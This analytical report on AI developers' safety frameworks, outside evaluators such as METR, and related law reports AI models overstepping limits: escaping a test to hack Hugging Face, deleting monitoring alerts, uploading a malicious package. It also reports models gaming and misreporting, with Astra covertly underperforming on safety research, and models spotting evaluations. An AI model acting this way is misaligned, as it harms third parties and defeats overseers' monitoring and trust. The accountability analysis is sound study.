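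But on the wording alone, the Midas Project has the better case. The safeguards column contains no such condition, although the phrase appears in the adjacent column and the drafters could have repeated it. In April 2025, ten months before the dispute, AI Lab Watch read the framework as requiring misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment of models with High cyber ability, though it added "probably". Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said in February that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher's article for the Midas Project, reports that the safety writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler agreed.

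Even on OpenAI's reading, the company needed to know that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It admitted that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes and its own experts' judgement. The system card also contained some evidence that the model might have such autonomy. OpenAI wrote that the model's performance in simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw it still making progress on difficult tasks after tens of hours.

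In one simulated attack, the model set off so many alerts that the test locked it out. It then found a key to the alert system, deleted the alerts and finished the task. This shows some ability to get around monitoring, the danger described in the framework's risk column. The exercise called for an attack, so the model's behavior doesn't show that it was misaligned.

OpenAI also used two different standards of proof. On hacking, it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold, but treated it as High because it could not rule that out. On long-range autonomy, it treated the ability as absent because its limited tests had not demonstrated it. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as about hacking, the safeguards would have applied on either reading of the table. This inconsistency weakens OpenAI's position more than the table's wording does.

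How to read the framework in this case remains disputed. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation, and Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to settle such a question before a model ships. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Daniell and colleagues, 2025) had analysed which actions the framework demands, encourages or merely allows, and reached the conclusion in its title. The Codex dispute partly supports that conclusion, because OpenAI says a safeguard introduced by the word "require" had a condition, which readers could not see.

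### The attack on Hugging Face

Five months later, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. It had switched off some safeguards for the test. Agents running on these models escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to steal the test answers.

The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. A letter from 15 state attorneys general, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), cites Hugging Face's count of more than 17,000 actions. OpenAI worked out that its models were responsible only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI. OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before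 the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Critics asked whether the unreleased model had passed the Critical threshold, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified strong enough protections. A model can qualify by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal, or by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...* that Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, thought the model had passed the threshold on a plain reading. But Johnston conceded that the flaws used against Hugging Face might not have been severe enough to count.

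OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about the threshold. In August, it announced that a different model, Astra, might be Critical. It described this as separate from the attack and did not rate the model that had carried out the attack.

Immediately after the attack, OpenAI paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restarted them one by one under tighter controls. By 18 August some Astra training and testing met the new security rules, but many other workloads were still on hold. Whether that satisfies a promise to "halt further development" depends on whether the new rules amounted to a Critical standard, and the framework lets OpenAI decide that.

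The attack also reopened the February dispute. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 as High for cybersecurity, and agents that work for days without human help seem to have long-range autonomy. If so, as Johnston argued, the misalignment safeguards should have applied even on OpenAI's own reading. OpenAI acknowledged in August that its monitoring had focused on internal use of its most advanced models and on their main training runs, and had not covered every run that used tools.

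That is an admitted gap in the safeguards, but it may not be a breach of the framework. OpenAI could argue that the framework's duty covers internal deployment and a test is not a deployment. This would be a weak defence for a test that ran hundreds of agents, but the framework gives nobody outside the company the authority to reject it.

A court might come closer to establishing whether OpenAI followed its own framework. California opened an investigation into the company in September and then served a subpoena (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). In November it sued, alleging among other things that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The state has not yet proved this, and it sued under unfair competition and public nuisance laws, so a judge could decide the case without ruling on what the framework required.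 OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit singled the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

### xAI, Google and Anthropic

The clearest breaches Gallagher describes are at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Signatories of the Seoul commitments had until February 2025 to publish a framework. xAI published a draft made up largely of placeholders by that deadline and a fuller version in August, six months late.

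Under that version, xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher objects that the danger of losing control of a model is arguably greater when it acts on its own, as coding models often do. Unless xAI had exempted coding models beforehand, this was a breach. OpenAI could at least cite a phrase in its framework that supported its reading.

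xAI's later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%, just inside the limit. The auditors in Gujarat also reported many readings just inside the legal limit, and most of those were probably invented. A single score proves nothing of the kind, but a company that trains the model and also runs the test can keep adjusting the model until it passes.

In Google's case, a safety report was missing or late. Google's framework commits it to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that reasons for longer. The updated version scored 84.6% on a set of reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, which is surely a material increase.

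When the Midas Project asked Google about new evaluations for its Deep Think update, Google said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. When asked again, Google said that it had carried out additional evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and that people had therefore been using the new model for a week before Google published its safety report.

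The inference is plausible, and Google's two answers are not reassuring. But the sentence Gallagher quotes commits Google only to evaluating, not to publishing, and Google says it did evaluate. If it ran the tests before 12 February, it may have kept its promise but told the public late.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause regardless of what rivals did. The promise had not yet applied, because the situation Anthropic feared had not arisen, so there was no breach. Gallagher cites an explanation from Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy. Karnofsky wrote that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", but he did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. If even a sympathetic insider felt this pressure, it probably exists at any company whose framework would impose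 an expensive delay. The pressure also affects the company's judgement of whether a model has crossed the threshold, which is the step outsiders are least able to check.

Gallagher also criticises the separate compliance framework that Anthropic published just before the California law took effect. The framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, while Anthropic's more detailed policy remains voluntary. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic had complied with the legally binding framework, because it requires so little.

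| Case | Best description | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Disputed reading | A ruling on the text by someone other than OpenAI |
| Hugging Face attack | Disputed reading | OpenAI's rating of the unreleased model, and a definition of internal deployment |
| xAI's late framework | Breach of the Seoul deadline | Already clear |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | Breach, on the Midas Project's account | Proof that xAI had exempted coding models beforehand |
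| Deep Think | Late report, possible breach | Dated records of Google's tests |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | Rule changed beforehand | Nothing left to settle |

The Grok case was easy to spot because xAI had set a numerical threshold and published the score. Watchdogs have much less to check when a company promises only to manage a risk "appropriately". They may therefore give developers a reason to write vaguer frameworks, which make safety harder to judge.

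### Facts that developers published against their own interest

The Midas Project based much of its case about GPT-5.3-Codex on OpenAI's own system card. The card also reported that hired testers had found six universal jailbreaks, tricks that reliably got past the model's cybersecurity filter, and that a British government team had found another in about ten hours. A company that cared only about looking compliant would have left all this out, as the Soviet Union left out its military laboratories.

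In July 2026, Anthropic voluntarily disclosed that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations during tests, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. By 9 September, Anthropic had disclosed four such incidents. According to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

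The first of these disclosures came nine days after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack. By then outsiders were looking for similar cases, and the affected organisations might have found the intrusions themselves, so Anthropic had some reason to disclose them first. It could have blamed only the configuration error, but it judged the models' behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

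OpenAI's disclosure of 4 November 2026 is more impressive, because there was no victim who could have forced OpenAI to make it. Staff had noticed GPT-6 Astra abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles while helping with some safety research. OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as research to make AI more capable. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reports that Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as capabilities research, a drop of more than a third. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

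Astra's underperformance was associated with its ethical doubts about the work, some of which involved teaching models to evade monitors. OpenAI said that openly refusing would arguably have been right for many such tasks. But Astra did worse work without saying so, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The gap had grown during training, and OpenAI could not find the exact cause. The admission is awkward because the company relies on monitoring as a safeguard and uses its models for research.

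OpenAI published the result two months after it released Astra, so customers who started using the model in September did not have the result at the time. OpenAI's framework may also apply here. Under the framework, if a model tends to undermine the safeguards placed on it, OpenAI's argument that those safeguards are sufficient must still hold. Poor work on safety research might count as undermining safeguards, and OpenAI decides whether it does.

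These disclosures are good evidence that developers don't hide everything embarrassing, but weaker evidence that they would report their own breaches. Both companies described what their models had done, and neither disclosure was an admission that the company had broken its framework. Admitting a breach could do a developer more harm, now that California can penalise developers for not following their own frameworks.

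### Google DeepMind's two accounts of its progress

Outsiders can't check some of the claims companies make, even detailed public ones. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that AI had not significantly sped up its own progress, although it wrote most of the company's production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal index of model ability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Gemini 4 Argon had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

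On 29 November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, gave a different impression in an interview. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Both statements could be true if AI is keeping progress at its usual rate when it would otherwise have slowed, which is the case Anthropic excluded from its own threshold. Kavukcuoglu's company would then have no speed-up to report, but he could still rightly credit AI with much of the gain. The situation may also have changed between October and late November, when the lab was releasing models unusually quickly, or Kavukcuoglu may have been speaking imprecisely.

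The difference matters because Google DeepMind's framework has a threshold for models that accelerate AI research. A report of steady progress suggests that the company has not reached it, while a claim of self-improvement makes the lab sound ahead of its rivals. Each statement suited its occasion, but that doesn't make either false. An outsider would need the index, the tests behind it and an estimate of what the researchers would have achieved without AI to choose between them. Anthropic gave the evaluator METR access to internal data on this question in the autumn, but Google DeepMind produced its index itself.

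### Breaches that nobody reports

The suspected breaches came to light because a company published a document or a test score, or because a victim noticed an intruder. Many steps in a framework produce no evidence that outsiders can see. If a safety committee approved a model without reading the evidence, or a team skipped a test and reused an old result, the published report could look the same as one from a company that had followed its framework.

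Even a perfectly candid developer may leave a failure undisclosed because it doesn't know the failure happened. If Hugging Face had not detected the intruder, OpenAI might have learned of the attack much later or not at all. The Iowa Attorney General's letter cites press reports that tests at OpenAI run at high speed and produce so much data that employees sometimes struggle to keep up. According to the lawsuit that Boone describes, OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

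The known cases may also be a small share of the total. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, far more than the handful of publicly known incidents. The state also accuses the company of refusing to give details of every incident it knows about. These are one side's claims in a lawsuit, and some of the incidents may have been trivial. OpenAI describes its response to the attack as extensive and transparent. But the figure became public because a state had the power to demand answers, and no framework had required OpenAI to publish it.

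Even the Hugging Face attack fell below the reporting threshold in California's AI safety law, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). A similar attack on a company with weaker security might have left no public record.

For the same reason, the number of known breaches is a poor way to rank developers. OpenAI appears so often partly because it publishes long system cards and wrote a framework specific enough for people to argue about whether it was followed. Nobody could accuse Alibaba or DeepSeek of breaking a framework, because neither had published one when Stelling and colleagues made their count.

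## What happens when outsiders examine AI developers

Some facts that developers leave out of their own reports have become public because the companies let outsiders investigate. The most active of these is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models and reviews developers' claims about risk. It accepts no payment for this work, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though developers give it access to models and free tokens, the units they use to measure and bill for model use.

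### What METR found in early 2026

Four competitors, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, took part in METR's first joint exercise. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, covers four weeks from 16 February. METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to unpublished information, such as how staff used them. It investigated "rogue deployments", in which AI agents run on their own without people knowing. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment.

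That finding is about what agents could have done, which is easier to establish than what they would do. It looks reasonable in hindsight, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face two months later. But those agents were trying to get test answers and had some of their safeguards switched off, so the attack only partly confirms the finding.

METR's reviews of individual risk reports show more clearly what an outsider can add to a self-assessment. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but considered the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its staff used the model. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people answer such questions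 unreliably. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the report if it had had nothing else to go on, but later evidence, including METR's own tests of the model, persuaded it.

The miscounted answer may have been an honest mistake, but readers who couldn't see the individual answers would have had little chance of noticing it. METR expected Anthropic to correct the public report, so it also wrote an updated review. It published both reviews and told readers to use the first, which kept the original criticism public.

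METR has also attacked companies' safeguards. One of its staff spent three weeks trying to get past part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. In October METR reported on a similar exercise at OpenAI, which a METR employee ran with someone from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. METR's *Updates* records that both exercises found new vulnerabilities. OpenAI said it had patched those that affected live systems, but METR had not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

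### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

From August 2026, Anthropic gave METR much deeper access, which Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls "employee-like". Six METR employees worked in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

The outside reviewers' main task was to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. They worked from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, or about half a person-year in total. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that they neither asked for nor received access to unreleased models.

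METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. It divided the rate at which scores rose after October 2025 by the rate before. A ratio of 2 means that one year now brings as much progress as two years did before.

| Calculation | Recent speed compared with the earlier speed |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times |
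| Allowing for uncertainty in each model's score | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Across other reasonable ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About twice, though 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it |

Most of the team accepted the overall judgement, which also drew on evidence other than benchmarks. The judgement applies only to well-specified tasks, where a test can show whether an answer is right. METR was unsure how far the gains extend to less clearly specified work.

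METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, this means that if Anthropic's speed doubled, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, but much less confident about the 80%, and Anthropic's own staff did not agree on a figure.

Anthropic staff said in informal polls that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave these estimates little weight. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run, and may find that the experiment was a bad idea. A company that assessed its acceleration by asking its employees could be wrong by a large factor even if they all answered honestly.

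Readers can't check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions included key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions and disclose where they depended on evidence it couldn't show.

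Anthropic also limited what METR could examine. It could decline individual requests, and midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, before METR had reached a conclusion. Anthropic may have had an innocent reason, but external verification requires evidence that the party being checked did not select, and Anthropic had some control over what METR saw.

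The conclusions were influential anyway. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that the report had led many people to expect advanced AI sooner. These people were relying more on METR's reputation than on anything they could read.

### The August risk report and the threshold

METR was able to compare Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 with the private version. Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 in the private version and thought this more likely too high than too low, then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that the speed-up was 1.97 on one important indicator.

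Anthropic's policy sets the capability threshold for AI-accelerated progress at a factor of 2. The public sentence said "less than two", which matched the central estimate and so was not false. But it omitted how close that estimate was to the threshold, and that Anthropic thought the threshold might already have been crossed. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. An outsider could spot this omission at once, but only with access to the right document.

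METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed what it called the early-warning threshold. The disagreement was therefore about whether the warning should have been triggered, and the answer came in November, when Anthropic had newer models.

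Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. In early November, it stated in its S-1, the disclosure document for the sale, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, according to Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted text. After comparing the public report with Anthropic's policy, Cotra concluded on 6 November that the company had probably already crossed the threshold.

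Four days later, Anthropic announced in an amended S-1 filing that it had met the threshold. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". This is consistent with its policy, which counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one.

The timing suggests that METR's work hastened the announcement, but doesn't prove it. American law penalises companies that mislead investors, which gave Anthropic a separate reason to be exact that month. As worded, the announcement also doesn't address METR's specific point about the July models. Crossing the threshold can make an outside review compulsory, so an announcement about expected models may leave room to argue over when that duty starts.

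### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators depend on employees who will talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an outside evaluator, and said that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

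Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee assigned to brief an evaluator can still share something the company had not cleared. An outsider would need to see the messages and the rules that applied to them to decide between the two accounts.

Whoever is right, the dismissals may make other employees more careful. The three said in a letter that they feared OpenAI's communications about the case had discouraged open disagreement on safety. An engineer who isn't sure what Korbak did wrong has a good reason to tell the next evaluator less. OpenAI still lets outside organisations assess its models on site, but they will learn less if staff have become cautious.

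Whistleblower law may not help much here. SB 53, California's law on frontier developers, protects certain employees who report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to deal with it, but not those who report it only to a non-profit evaluator.

### Who chooses, pays, sees and publishes

Researchers have proposed more formal arrangements than those METR has negotiated. Homewood and colleagues offer minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive options for each part of a compliance review: who does it, what the reviewer sees, how much the public learns and how the findings affect releases. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have deep, secure access to non-public information and to judge companies against outside standards as well as the companies' own claims. The highest of their four assurance levels would involve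 continuous checking.

In either scheme the company would probably choose and pay the reviewer unless a law required otherwise, and that arrangement produced false passes in Gujarat. METR avoids the payment problem by relying on donations. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. But Anthropic still chose METR, and METR needs access to companies to do its work. METR acknowledged in its November report that criticising redactions could affect that access in future.

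Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR is too closely tied to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. By METR's own account, some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties would generally have to step aside. A member of the METR team at Anthropic had also discussed a job there and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

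Gyges wrote in September, before METR published its finding about the August risk report. A captured evaluator would be unlikely to have drawn attention to the 1.97 figure, so the charge about independence now looks too strong. The charge about authority still holds, because METR can only publish. Anthropic has compared its arrangement to the resident inspectors whom regulators place in large banks, but those inspectors work for a government that can penalise the bank.

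An outside reviewer's freedom to publish has varied with the terms of each engagement. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked under older terms that let Anthropic veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but they had seen only the company's internal report.

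Anthropic gave up the veto under the terms it announced in October. It can require redactions in narrow, preset categories such as customer data and model architecture details, and METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. This power sounds much narrower than the right to remove "any non-public information" that applied to the November assessment. That assessment began two months before the announcement, which might explain the difference. The next one will be a better test of the new terms.

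A government body can avoid some of these problems because its funding and survival don't depend on developers. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests many leading models before their release. But it relies on companies to submit them, and *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model in September 2026. On 3 December, a British minister told MPs that AISI "continues to test the world's most capable models" before deployment (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). Both statements can be accurate, because AISI can test most models and still miss one that a company withholds.

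### What the law requires

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, turned some voluntary promises into legal duties when it took effect in January 2026. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report certain serious incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. The law does not require an outside audit. Developers must describe how much they used third-party evaluators, but they can comply by saying they used them very little.

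New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing to changes that brought it closer to California's law. The act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and is due to take effect in January 2027. A reference guide for lab staff that METR lists under January 2026 covers both laws, along with Illinois's SB 315 and the European Union's code of practice.

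The EU code, published in July 2025, goes further than SB 53 on outside review. It is a voluntary way for companies to show they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any. The second exception is realistic for now, but it means that a shortage of evaluators weakens the duty to use them.

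The American companies that signed the White House's Accord on Super Intelligence, including Anthropic, made a looser promise. They pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. A developer could keep that pledge with an arrangement as limited as the review by Jurkovic and colleagues or as extensive as METR's eleven weeks.

### What developers say against it

Security is the most serious objection, because each outsider who knows a company's secrets is another person an attacker can target. METR (2026) describes two security incidents of its own that year. In March attackers stole a key that gave paid access to public models and ran up a large bill. In May attackers probed METR's systems and tried, but failed, to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as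 near misses and spent more on security.

Embedding evaluators with the developer is a partial solution. If they work in its offices and on its laptops, less material has to leave the building.

Developers also worry about helping competitors, the reason Anthropic gave for its redactions. On 27 November Liam Byrne, the chair of a committee of British MPs, asked Anthropic for the full text of the November report. Anthropic refused a week later. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, wrote that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

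Byrne (2026) replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepting that there was a case for not publishing the material but asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne has the better argument, because a company can keep a document from its rivals and still show it to a second reader. MPs may not be the best choice, since they would struggle to judge estimates of algorithmic progress, and every extra copy is a risk. AISI would be a better choice. Its staff could read the redacted evidence and report only whether METR's conclusions follow from it.

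Cost seems a weaker objection for the largest companies. METR's assessment took about half a year of one person's time, and because METR took no payment, Anthropic's direct costs were mainly tokens, equipment, desks and its employees' hours. The burden would be heavier for a smaller developer. For everyone else, delay may be the larger problem. METR's verdict on the models Anthropic had in mid-July appeared on 5 November, and a review that takes almost four months can't inform a decision about whether to start using a model inside the company.

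Few people are qualified to do this work. Anthropic wants evaluators who understand how tests of frontier models go wrong, including cases where a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. It also wants them to own no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially. Many people with this expertise have worked for a developer or could easily do so, as METR's disclosure about the job offer shows.

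More evaluators would help. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture, and it has held early talks with Hugging Face. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Repeatable tests ease the shortage of evaluators a little, because a second team can rerun a test it didn't design. They also let one evaluator check another, as the engineering colleges checked the auditors in Gujarat.

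None of this would stop a developer that set out to deceive its reviewers. After its first review of an Anthropic risk report, in 2025, METR wrote that its practices would not be robust against a company that tried to game them. METR later had much better access, but it still relied largely on records and interviews that Anthropic provided.

### Models that suspect a test

Outside evaluators and the companies both test models partly by putting them in invented situations where they could misbehave, but models increasingly detect signs that the situations are invented. Better access and more money would not remove this difficulty.

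AISI found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model that considers this may not believe it, and a model that does believe it may not behave differently. But if its behavior does change, the evaluation's results can be badly wrong.

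Suppose that a model would take a dangerous shortcut in 5% of real situations, but never does so when it identifies a situation as a possible test. Evaluators run 1,000 trials, and the model identifies 960 of them as possible tests. In the other 40, it takes the shortcut about twice (5% of 40). The evaluators report a rate of 0.2%, which is 25 times too low. Running 10,000 trials would make the estimate more precise, but the same bias would remain.

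Tests can also overstate how recklessly a model behaves in ordinary use, because a model may take more risks when it thinks nothing real is at stake. This may have happened when Claude models broke into real organisations during what was supposed to be a simulation. Evaluators therefore can't assume that every test understates the risk.

Anthropic's August risk report lists as a limitation that models' awareness of being tested may be more widespread than the company believes. Evaluators can make their scenarios more realistic, though models may get better at recognising those too. Evaluators can also study what models do in ordinary work, where there is no test to notice. Outsiders rarely have access to records of that work, which is a good argument for placing evaluators inside companies.

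For now, evaluators can often tell when a model suspects it is being tested because it writes down its reasoning. AISI also found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. A later model might therefore recognise a test without leaving a sign in the transcript.

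## What the cases share, where they differ, and what they predict

Unlike a fermenter under inspection, AI models increasingly detect when someone is testing them. Differences like this limit how far lessons from weapons treaties apply to AI developers. But the same five questions apply to every regime, and many of the answers are similar.

| Regime | Who takes part | Accuracy | Who examines the reports | What follows | Effect on behaviour |
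|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BWC declarations | 54% of members by mid-August 2025 | Several serious omissions known | Nobody has the job | Almost nothing | No good evidence of any |
| Article 36 reviews | About 10% of members known to do them | Unknown, because results are secret | Nobody outside the government | Sometimes conditions or a refusal | Restrictions on some Dutch and Belgian weapons |
| Iraq after 1991 | Iraq alone, under compulsion | False for at least four years | UN inspectors | Sanctions stayed in place | Some banned missile work stopped under monitoring |
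| Chemical Weapons Convention | 37% of members filed on time for 2025 | Syria's was incomplete for a decade | International inspectors, at declared sites | Visits and further questions | Syria gave up the chemicals it declared |
| UN torture reports | All members must report | Hard to check | Ten independent experts, in public | Published criticism | Improvement after repeated questioning, cause uncertain |
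| Responsible Care, before outside checks | Every member of the trade association | Unchecked | No outsider | No expulsions | Probably no cut in emissions, but fewer accidents |
| Gujarat audits, before the reform | About 70% of factories | About a third of passes were false | A regulator that distrusted them | Penalties for the worst polluters | Pollution fell only after the reform |
| AI safety frameworks | 60–70% of the Seoul signatories | Outsiders have found some omissions | METR and a few others, largely on the companies' terms | Criticism, and possible fines in California | OpenAI paused some training in August 2026 |

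Participation is a poor guide to the other columns, as Responsible Care shows.

In Iraq, Syria and Gujarat, outsiders who had their own evidence found the reports badly wrong. Iraq and Syria were already under suspicion, so we can learn little from them about reports in general. Gujarat is better evidence, because the researchers studied several hundred factories without picking out the suspicious ones.

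Behaviour changed most clearly where someone checked the reports and a bad result had serious consequences. The Dutch weapon reviews are an exception, since no outsider sees them. They seem to work because the commission reviews a weapon before the ministry buys it, and because the minister's decision binds the armed forces. An AI company could copy both features without giving outsiders access, though OpenAI's internal reviewers can still only make recommendations.

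### Whether arms control is a fair comparison

Most of the published argument is about nuclear weapons. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive and the UN secretary-general both suggested an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, replied that AI and nuclear technology are too different. FIIA's *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (2024) describes a debate over whether such analogies are useful or a distraction, and says both sides choose their examples too selectively.

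AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* gives three reasons for rejecting the analogy. AI has far more uses than nuclear technology. It has no scarce ingredient like enriched uranium that a few governments could control. A country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, while the value of AI rises gradually with its quality. The article favors modeling AI governance on bodies that set standards, such as the US Food and Drug Administration.

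Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, object to verification itself. In a passage they say Claude largely wrote, they call it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that inspectors can count, because the same model can draft a legal brief and then a phishing campaign "with no inspectable change in inventory". They also expect China to cheat on any agreement while American courts hold American companies to it.

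These are good arguments against a treaty that limits AI the way treaties limit missiles, but they apply much less to self-assessment. A company's reasons for understating a risk don't depend on whether its product is a weapon, and the factories in Gujarat understated their pollution without any military secrets to protect. If inspectors really had nothing to inspect, the public would have to rely even more on what developers report about themselves.

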